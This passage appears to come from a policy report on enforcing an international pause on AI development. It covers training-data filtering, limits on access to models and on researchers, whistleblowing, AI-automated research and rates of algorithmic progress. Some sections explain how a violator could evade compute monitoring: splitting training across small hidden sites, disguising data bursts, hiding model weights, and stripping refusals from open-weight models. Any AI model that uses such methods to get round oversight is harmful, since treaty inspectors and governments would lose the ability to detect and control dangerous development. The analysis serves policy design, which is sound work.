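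*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested withholding data by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data from which text related to biological threats had been filtered out. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about that subject and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

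The result is encouraging, but the attack was small. By the usual approximation, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly nine hours on a single H100. Filtering would probably hinder an individual or a small group. The experiment provides little evidence about whether it would hinder a government, which could do far more training and has its own biologists. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool.

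Filtering seems to work less well for hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from this open-weight model's training data. In the company's own test of exploiting flaws in real software, the released model completed 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

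British and American government institutes had tested K3 and found it well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Further training more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's own test, even though Moonshot had removed the cyberattack material.

The likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Withholding data may look more promising for biology partly because the *Deep Ignorance* models were small and the tests relied more on specific knowledge. It may work less well for larger models. Anthropic reports that a model distilled from a leading one could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject, seemingly because better general reasoning carries over.

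Filtering also depends on the developer's cooperation. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's competing open-weight model scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, so anyone who found K3.1 Pro too limited could download DeepSeek's instead. A treaty could require developers in every member country to filter certain biological data from the models they release. This would be inexpensive and would probably make misuse by amateurs harder, but it would not stop anyone from training a more capable model.

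### Private data, experts and access to leading models

Even if public text can't be withheld, a supporter of data control could argue that the best data is scarce. Developers compete for private records of how people use their products and pay specialists to write difficult tasks. Both kinds of data can matter a great deal late in training, when a model is learning particular skills, and a few companies own or sell much of the best material.

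Withholding this data would inconvenience a violator, but a large state could produce its own. Chinese companies already employ specialists to prepare training material, according to the documents Reuters reviewed. Anyone with users can also collect private records. Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its own model, then replayed the users' sessions through Claude to make training data. A small private group would have more trouble finding experts and users, though at the strictest cap it could do a lot with public text alone.

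Access to the leading models is the strongest candidate for withholding. A few companies supply it, and they keep the weights on their own servers. These companies can count every token a customer receives and close the customer's account. Model access resembles rented compute in this way, and AI companies could use the same know-your-customer checks as cloud providers. If the United States and China both joined an agreement, they could apply one standard to all their companies. That would remove the weakly guarded alternatives used today by distillers, who train models on the outputs of other models.

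The agreement might go further and require AI companies to refuse to help outsiders with AI development. Anthropic tried a mild version in June 2026, when it launched its Fable 5 model with hidden safeguards that weakened some answers about AI development. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the company's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. He reported the next day that, after researchers protested, Anthropic had apologised and agreed that users should be able to see such safeguards. A treaty would give companies better grounds for these limits, but they would still have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary software work.

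The main weakness of this control is that developers can also train on the outputs of open-weight models. Moonshot says its open-weight model K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that can run K3.1 Pro on its own chips can collect as many answers about programming as it likes, and no company can cut off its access. Guarding the outputs of the leading closed models therefore withholds useful training data only for abilities in which those models are still clearly better.

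Withholding the outputs of strong AI models could be useful in a pause, since it would slow a non-party that was trying to catch up, and the companies already have commercial reasons to do it. It would have much less effect on a party that cheats. If that party is the United States or China, it can train on the outputs of its own strong models, which their developers can hand over without anyone outside the country knowing.

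## Could limits on researchers and research be enforced?

Researchers look like a better chokepoint than data because a researcher, unlike a dataset, can be in only one place at a time. Governments can find researchers, question them, pay them or stop them at a border.

Governments could keep researchers from moving abroad, forbid certain research, or encourage insiders to report violations. These measures stop different violators, and they can interfere with each other.

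### How many people can build a leading model?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, based on the contributor lists that developers publish. Six of these lists name 2,708 people in total: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. The estimate is higher because several other companies publish no such list.

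Far fewer researchers may be essential. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model.

The table shows how many interviews inspectors would have to hold each working day to see everyone in a group once a year.

| Group | People | Interviews per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted to lead the development of a leading model | under 150 | fewer than 1 |
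| Technical staff at the top AI companies | about 5,000 | 20 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | about 70,000 | 280 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | about 1 million | 4,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions, perhaps tens of millions | tens of thousands |

Inspectors could manage the first two groups and perhaps the third. The counts date from 2025, and the companies have probably grown since.

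The three Chinese lists contain only a fifth of the names, but developers differ in whom they credit, so that share is weak evidence of how talent is divided between the two countries. The lists show that fewer than 200 people were enough to build a model near the frontier, so a country outside the agreement would not need to attract many.

### Keeping researchers from moving

For years most of China's best AI researchers went abroad and stayed there. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, counted 2,800 Chinese researchers who had papers accepted over a decade at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About three-quarters of them worked outside China, and 85% of those were in the United States. Georgetown University's CSET found that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who finished AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

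Most top Chinese AI researchers already in the United States still stay there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers who had first degrees from Chinese universities, worked or studied at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share returning to China could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

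A low rate of return can still matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023.

Fewer researchers now seem to leave China. Chinese institutions employed 11% of the NeurIPS authors sampled in 2019 and 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. In a 2025 study of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had then returned to China.

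The US and Chinese governments have both made it harder for researchers to move. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays for Chinese students since 2018 and several prosecutions of Chinese researchers that later collapsed. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas. In China, The Information reported in March 2025, some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports.

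Travel limits would do little to stop the United States or China from breaking a pause, because each already has more than enough researchers at home. They could even backfire. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, Simon (2026) argues that ending educational exchange with China could weaken America's talent base more than it harms China.

Limits on researchers are better used against a country outside the agreement that has money and chips but few experts. Members could forbid their citizens to work on AI there and watch for job offers. Even then, 200 recruits would be only 0.3% of 70,000 conference attendees.

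### Forbidding research

As well as limiting compute, Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for getting around the compute limits in other ways
- better ways of making AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

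An international office would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled, and governments would monitor the controlled ones. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and take reports from anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident. To check on one another, the United States and China would interview people who had worked on restricted topics and track where they were employed. They would also place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. Inspectors at permitted training runs would look for methods not on the approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

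The draft lets the researcher's own government oversee the interviews, to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. This weakens the interviews, because a scientist in a secret state project is unlikely to confess with an official from that state in the room.

A research ban would probably work best against research done openly. Most researchers want a legal job, a salary and published work, and a ban would threaten all three. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project that needs many researchers and chips, but acknowledge that a handful of people exploring a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

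### Freedom, secrecy and know-how

Forbidding research also means forbidding some speech, which would face legal challenges in the United States. Scher and colleagues reply that American law already forbids some speech about research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies stop inventors from publishing or using their own inventions. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether the nuclear rule is constitutional. It might have done so after the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case.

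Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996. This precedent is discouraging because Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread around the world within a few years of its release in 1991. Anyone with a computer could copy and run it. Nuclear secrecy has held up better, partly because a bomb design is of little use without uranium or plutonium. Similarly, a method for training large AI models is of little use to most people as long as it needs thousands of chips, but a method that ran well on a few could spread more like PGP did.

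A publication ban would also affect some developers more than others. The leading American companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published a good deal about theirs.

Much of what researchers know is not written down, such as which experiments are worth running and why a large training run has failed. They learn it by practice. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design depends so heavily on this tacit knowledge that it could be partly lost if designers stopped working and trained no successors. The same argument suggests that a long pause would slowly make a violation harder. This loss of knowledge would help much less in the first few years, when thousands of people would still remember how to build a leading model. Any country that secretly kept a team working would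 also gain an advantage.

A third worry is that a repressive government could use a register of AI researchers and their jobs for surveillance. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more, and that narrow rules and international oversight could limit abuse. Their reply may justify accepting the risk, but it doesn't protect a researcher whose government already holds their passport.

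### What happened to the Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost their incomes, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, paid these scientists to do peaceful research. Scher and colleagues cite the center as a precedent for tracking where experts work and for offering them incentives as well as penalties.

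Some evidence suggests that the grants helped. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists in the early 2000s. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. These are survey answers, which may differ from what the scientists would have done.

Paying the right people proved difficult. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined a related American programme and found that over half the scientists paid in the projects it reviewed had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction. The programmes also did not reach everyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2011 that a foreign expert from another country's nuclear weapons programme had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Journalists identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a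 former Soviet scientist, who denied helping Iran build a bomb.

AI researchers would be easier to identify than Soviet scientists were in the 1990s, but more expensive to pay. *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mentions Chinese recruitment packages with signing bonuses above $400,000 and alleged bonuses of up to $100 million in the United States. Paying all 5,000 technical staff $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, little more than Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia chips. Most of them could also find other well-paid work, which many of the Soviet scientists could not.

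### Learning about violations from insiders

Whistleblowers could reveal what satellites and power meters miss, such as a project's purpose. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including how a model was developed and how many chips a factory made.

The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report a violation in good faith, along with their families. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting. Members would offer them asylum and arrange safe travel, so confiscating passports to keep talent at home would remove a whistleblower's best escape route.

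A good tip could lead to an inspection of the suspected site within 24 hours. But the governing council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Other governments would still learn something from the refusal.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each insider independently has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one of n people does so is:

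1 − 0.99^n

For a project of 150 people this is 78% a year, but for 15 people it is only 14%.

A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chances could be far lower. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s, then secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected this, especially after an anthrax outbreak in 1979, but learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

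AI researchers may be more willing to speak up, at least in Western companies. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of the major Western AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Signing a statement that one's chief executive also signed takes much less courage than exposing a secret government project, but the signatures suggest that many insiders would see a violation as dangerous and not merely illegal.

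### When AI does the research

All of these controls depend on research needing human researchers, and AI is taking over a growing share of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. In one experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, AI agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 combined hours of work. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

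The best outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

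Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

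Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project. Models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, and labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up:

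2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra raises this to about 10, because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they get about a 12-times boost from AI. Self-reports like this are unreliable, and the calculation depends on a very simple model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR overestimates AI's contribution to that acceleration. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, limiting the compute available for research would be more effective than METR's figures suggest.

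METR's work is also a trial of the embedded auditors in the draft treaty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic has not released, so outsiders could easily have missed it. A team equal to two and a half full-time staff found it in under three months. But Anthropic had invited the team in, and even so it removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic also offered a job to one member of the team, who declined. Treaty auditors would need the right to show such evidence to other governments, and rules about whom they could work for afterwards.

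### From researchers to chips

An AI researcher needs no visa and can't defect, but it can't work without chips. Tadepalli uses a formula that shows how this changes the effect of a compute limit:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If people do all the research and a treaty removes 90% of the chips, labour stays the same and progress falls to 0.1^0.45, or 35% of its former rate. If AI does all the research, losing 90% of the chips also removes 90% of the labour, and progress falls to 10% because the exponents on compute and labour add up to 1. Real research is somewhere between these cases, but the more of it AI does, the more it depends on compute.

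The change would weaken the controls on people. A secret project that once needed 150 researchers might need 15, which in the earlier example would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 78% to 14%. A country with few experts could use AI instead if it had enough chips and a good enough model. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work. This would help with models that companies run on their own servers, but it would do little for open-weight models because users can remove the refusals.

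Limits on large training runs would also miss much of this work. An AI system that writes code and plans experiments is already trained, and Scher and colleagues say that detecting dangerous uses of a running model is much harder than detecting the training of a new one. Their draft could mostly set the problem aside because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research substantially. METR's findings suggest that models now can. Slow connections between groups of chips would prevent large training runs but would not stop AI systems from doing research.

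Anthropic's experiment cost about $22.50 per agent-hour, which gives a rough idea of the hardware involved. At November's rental price for a B300, that would rent about three of these chips per agent, or roughly eight H100-equivalents, including any used for the agents' experiments.

| AI researchers working at once | H100-equivalents | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.02 MW |
| 150 | 1,200 | 1.2 MW |
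| 5,000 | 39,000 | 39 MW |

Satellites would probably find the largest of these sites but miss the other two. The draft by Scher and colleagues would not require the smallest site to be monitored. That site could repeat Anthropic's whole experiment in a little over two weeks. Testing new methods on leading models takes far more compute than that experiment did, so a small hidden site could find promising ideas but would struggle to prove that they work at full scale.

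Inspectors at declared sites would need to know what the chips are used for as well as how many there are. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job and let auditors check how much compute goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown reduces that share from 66% to 20%, with about half of all compute going to customers. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to deceive them. At a company with a million H100s, that error would be 60,000 chips, enough for more than 7,000 AI researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing similar figures for the use of compute, along with how much AI research AI itself performs. A company could publish these figures without a treaty, but auditors would still have to decide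 which jobs count as research. For example, a customer's request to improve training code could be ordinary software work or part of a forbidden project.

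## How fast does control of compute weaken?

Limits on chips work only while training a dangerous AI system takes a lot of compute. Every year, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so even inspectors who make no mistakes could fail once a forbidden model can be trained on chips they cannot find. This is the main objection to basing a pause on compute.

Each year, developers need less compute to train a model of a given capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better training data. The faster it happens, the sooner a compute limit stops being useful. Recent estimates of the yearly reduction in compute range from twofold to sixtyfold.

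### How soon a hidden cluster could catch up

Suppose that an ability takes C0 FLOP to train today, and that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it is:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

A hidden cluster that can perform K FLOP in a year-long run therefore comes within reach of the ability after:

t = log(C0 / K) / log(g)

Satellites may miss a site with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If training a model with a given ability takes 10^27 FLOP today, that requirement has to fall about eightfold before the cluster can meet it in a year. The table gives the wait in years for this cluster and for smaller ones.

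| Hidden H100s | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 21 | 12 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 | 10 | 4.9 |

These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous ability takes. If it takes 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27, the cluster in the top row can reach it now. The lower rows also assume that the same rate continues for years or decades, and it may not.

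A ban on AI research would lower g, and the first column shows roughly what a fairly successful ban might achieve. Halving the pace of progress doubles every waiting time. Automated research would raise g. If methods improve two to three times as fast as before, as Cotra infers from METR's findings at Anthropic, a g of 3 becomes 9 to 27, and the wait in the top row drops from 1.9 years to between 8 and 11 months.

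A limit on chips might not stop that acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled AI research with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast AI becomes more efficient; existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

### Measured rates

Most proposals for a pause rely on a figure from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. They compared language models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The study covers pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text, but not post-training, the later stages that teach the model particular skills.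 It also ends before the first reasoning models appeared in 2024.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer data and put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of ability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same methods at several sizes within each family, so the differences between sizes show the effect of extra compute alone. They estimated the remaining progress, from better methods, at about sixfold a year. But the estimate depends heavily on the family used. Two families give four- or fivefold, and the third gives twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

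A more direct method is to pick a test score and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it over time. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) does this for models released between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across score levels was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was 57-fold. Individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which shows how much a few unusual models can distort the result.

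One reader objected that the high figures came from two wasteful models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which made every later model look efficient. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader's own forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold fall, so he or she and Scher disagreed about the method more than about the rate.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models and found slower progress in the methods that all developers share. Improvements in these methods made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4 times as effective each year. The compute needed for a given result fell faster for the most efficient small models. In January 2023, a major developer needed about 10^23 FLOP to reach a low score on a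 broad test of knowledge. By early 2025, a fiftieth of that was enough, which is below the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would begin monitoring.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews most of these estimates. Its writer, Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 study, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Ho now guesses that the rate is tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

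| Source | Method | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | statistical model of pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 tests on one scale | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Scher, 2025 | least compute to reach each score | 16-fold median, 57-fold average |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | shared methods in 809 models | about 3.4-fold |
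| Epoch AI, 2026 | judgement, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

Prices give a rough check on these estimates. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of running a model that reaches a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. Better methods account for about threefold of that, and cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest. These figures are for running models rather than training them, but they fit the lower estimates better than the sixtyfold one.

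All of these rates depend on tests that developers try to do well on. Newer models may have trained on similar or identical questions, which would make progress look faster than it is.

### Catching up is easier than going first

Scher separates two rates that people often confuse: how fast others can match an ability that some model already has, and how fast better methods would bring an ability that no model has yet. The high estimates are for the first rate. Followers know that the goal is possible, can often read how the leader reached it, and can distill the leader's model.

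The rate depends on whether the pause takes effect before or after someone trains a dangerous model. If it takes effect before, a violator has nothing to copy. The 10^27 FLOP requirement in the earlier example would then fall at the slower rate, perhaps two- to tenfold a year, and the hidden cluster would need one to three years to meet it. If the pause comes after, the requirement could fall nearer 16-fold a year, and the hidden cluster could meet it in about nine months.

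Secrecy about methods can also slow a violator. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, mostly on smaller models. A hidden project without that know-how would need many more chips than the best laboratories do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that this only delays small developers, who eventually catch up as long as some improvements keep reaching the whole field.

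The same differences make any single compute threshold imprecise. Even among models from one company, and after adjusting for release date, the top tenth were 41 times as efficient as the bottom tenth. An unusually efficient model trained just under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Does most of the gain appear only at large scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions produced the progress. The 2024 study implied that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested,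 including the change from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer, made methods only about eight times as efficient. Even with other researchers' estimates for the untested improvements, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

They then trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the experiments. If the trend continues to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the total gain for the period is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more at larger scale.

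If this is right, much of the measured progress came from spending more compute on a few old ideas, and a cap on compute would stop that kind of progress even without a research ban. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Researchers would also find it harder to discover another advance like the transformer, because small training runs wouldn't show the benefit of an idea that helps only in huge ones.

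There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this finding. The experiments with the older design stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the figure for 2023 extends the trend across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation heroic, and notes that the experiments did not test better data or post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another cause, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because their employers were paying for large scale. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small clusters.

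The finding is also less reassuring about small clusters than it first seems. In these experiments, "small" means about 10^16 FLOP, a scale at which a decade of better methods brought only about a 20-fold gain. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, can perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. That is more than the 2023 training scale that Gundlach and colleagues use, so such a cluster is big enough to get the whole 3,360-fold gain.

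Better data is the other likely explanation for the high rates. Epoch AI compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. The training data has changed much more. Developers have replaced raw web text with filtered, rewritten and model-generated material, and they spend billions of dollars on it. A research ban that covered network designs but ignored data would therefore leave a large part of g unaffected.

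### Faster chips

Chips improve too, though more slowly. Scher and Thiergart put the gain in computing power per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives an average of about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. This gain multiplies the gain from better methods. At g = 3, chips that improve 1.3-fold a year raise the combined rate to 3.9-fold a year, and a violator who can keep replacing 10,000 chips with newer ones reaches the ability in 1.5 years instead of 1.9.

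An agreement can stop this source of erosion more easily than the others. If members halt or track chip production, a hidden cluster has to keep using the chips it started with, and those wear out. Computing power per watt also matters more for a hidden site than computing power per dollar, because electricity use and cooling reveal it.

### Training across many small sites

A violator could also split one large training run among sites that are each too small to notice. Normally the chips in a training run exchange results after every step, which requires very fast links. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In small experiments with eight groups of chips, this worked about as well as normal training with a five-hundredth of the communication.

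The company Prime Intellect used a version of the method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens of text. It used up to 112 H100 chips at a time, spread over three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost roughly $120,000 at November 2026 rental prices if the chips worked as efficiently as they would in one building. This is far less compute than the leading models use, but the strictest proposed cap is only 17 times higher.

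The number of sites a violator needs depends on the cap. These figures assume a year of training and no loss from splitting the work, so the real numbers would be higher.

| Cap (FLOP) | Sites with 16 H100s each | Sites with 1,000 H100s each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5 | 1 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 1 |
| 10^27 | about 5,000 | about 80 |

Five small rooms of chips would be enough to break the strictest cap. A state might hide 80 sites with 1,000 chips each, but it would have to keep them all secret for a year, and a single defector or suspicious electricity bill could expose the project. Both schemes would be illegal because the draft treaty counts chips that work on the same job as a single cluster, but detecting them would be difficult.

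Barnett (2026) suggests several responses in *The Closing Window*. Members could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, because methods like DiLoCo require every site to hold a copy of the whole model. They could also lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but that would require more intrusive searches. Internet providers could look for the regular bursts of data that the sites exchange, though a competent violator could probably disguise them. Barnett also notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for distributed training, which is why the draft treaty would restrict that research.

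These methods also weaken one proposal for monitoring declared data centres, which is to slow the links between groups of chips so that they can't train a model together. This works only if joint training needs a lot of traffic between the groups. As it comes to need less, inspectors have to slow the links further, and at some point that interferes with permitted work.

### More ability after pre-training

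Developers can improve a model substantially after pre-training. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, individual post-training techniques have typically improved models as much as using 5 to 30 times more pre-training compute would. Early reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times more pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by doing more post-training on a smaller model.

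A single discovery of this size can use up years of a treaty's safety margin at once. At g = 3, a tenfold gain is worth about two years of ordinary progress. In the earlier example it would cut the requirement from 10^27 FLOP to 10^26, which the 10,000 hidden chips could perform in under ten months. (Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year already includes such gains, so they shouldn't be added to it.)

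This is why the draft treaty also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. That limit is hard to set well because nobody publishes enough about post-training compute to show how quickly the gains grow with it, and because many useful techniques, including distillation on a few thousand examples, take far less than 10^23 FLOP.

Part of the gain from reasoning comes from letting the model compute for longer each time someone uses it, and a training cap doesn't limit that. Scher thinks the extra expense will rarely stop anyone, citing a study in which AI models wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic of Scher's estimate replied that the cost does matter for the hardest tasks models can do today. Barnett adds that if dangerous results require very long reasoning, they may also require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. That gives some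 protection against a small group, but not against a government with a few thousand unwatched chips.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The formula for g describes the compute needed to train a model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to train it again, and anyone who wants the abilities it already has needs only the few chips required to run it.

According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few chips. The weights of the largest open models fill about a terabyte, which takes a little more than two hours to copy over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. A cluster of 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites, could run many of these models.

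Keeping the weights private only partly helps. Barnett argues that governments could not prove to one another that they had deleted a dangerous model, even if they had. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and a developer could hide one on a disk. Once such a model exists, members would have to monitor how chips are used as well as what they train, even in quite small clusters.

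An agreement can therefore freeze the abilities of released models but not reverse them, and those abilities increase while governments negotiate. Each new open-weight model also gives violators a better base for further training and saves them the entire cost of pre-training it.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Chinese developers are the best real-world example of what a group with restricted compute can do. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index of AI abilities has been American. Chinese models have reached the same level an average of 7 months later, with gaps of 4 to 14 months.

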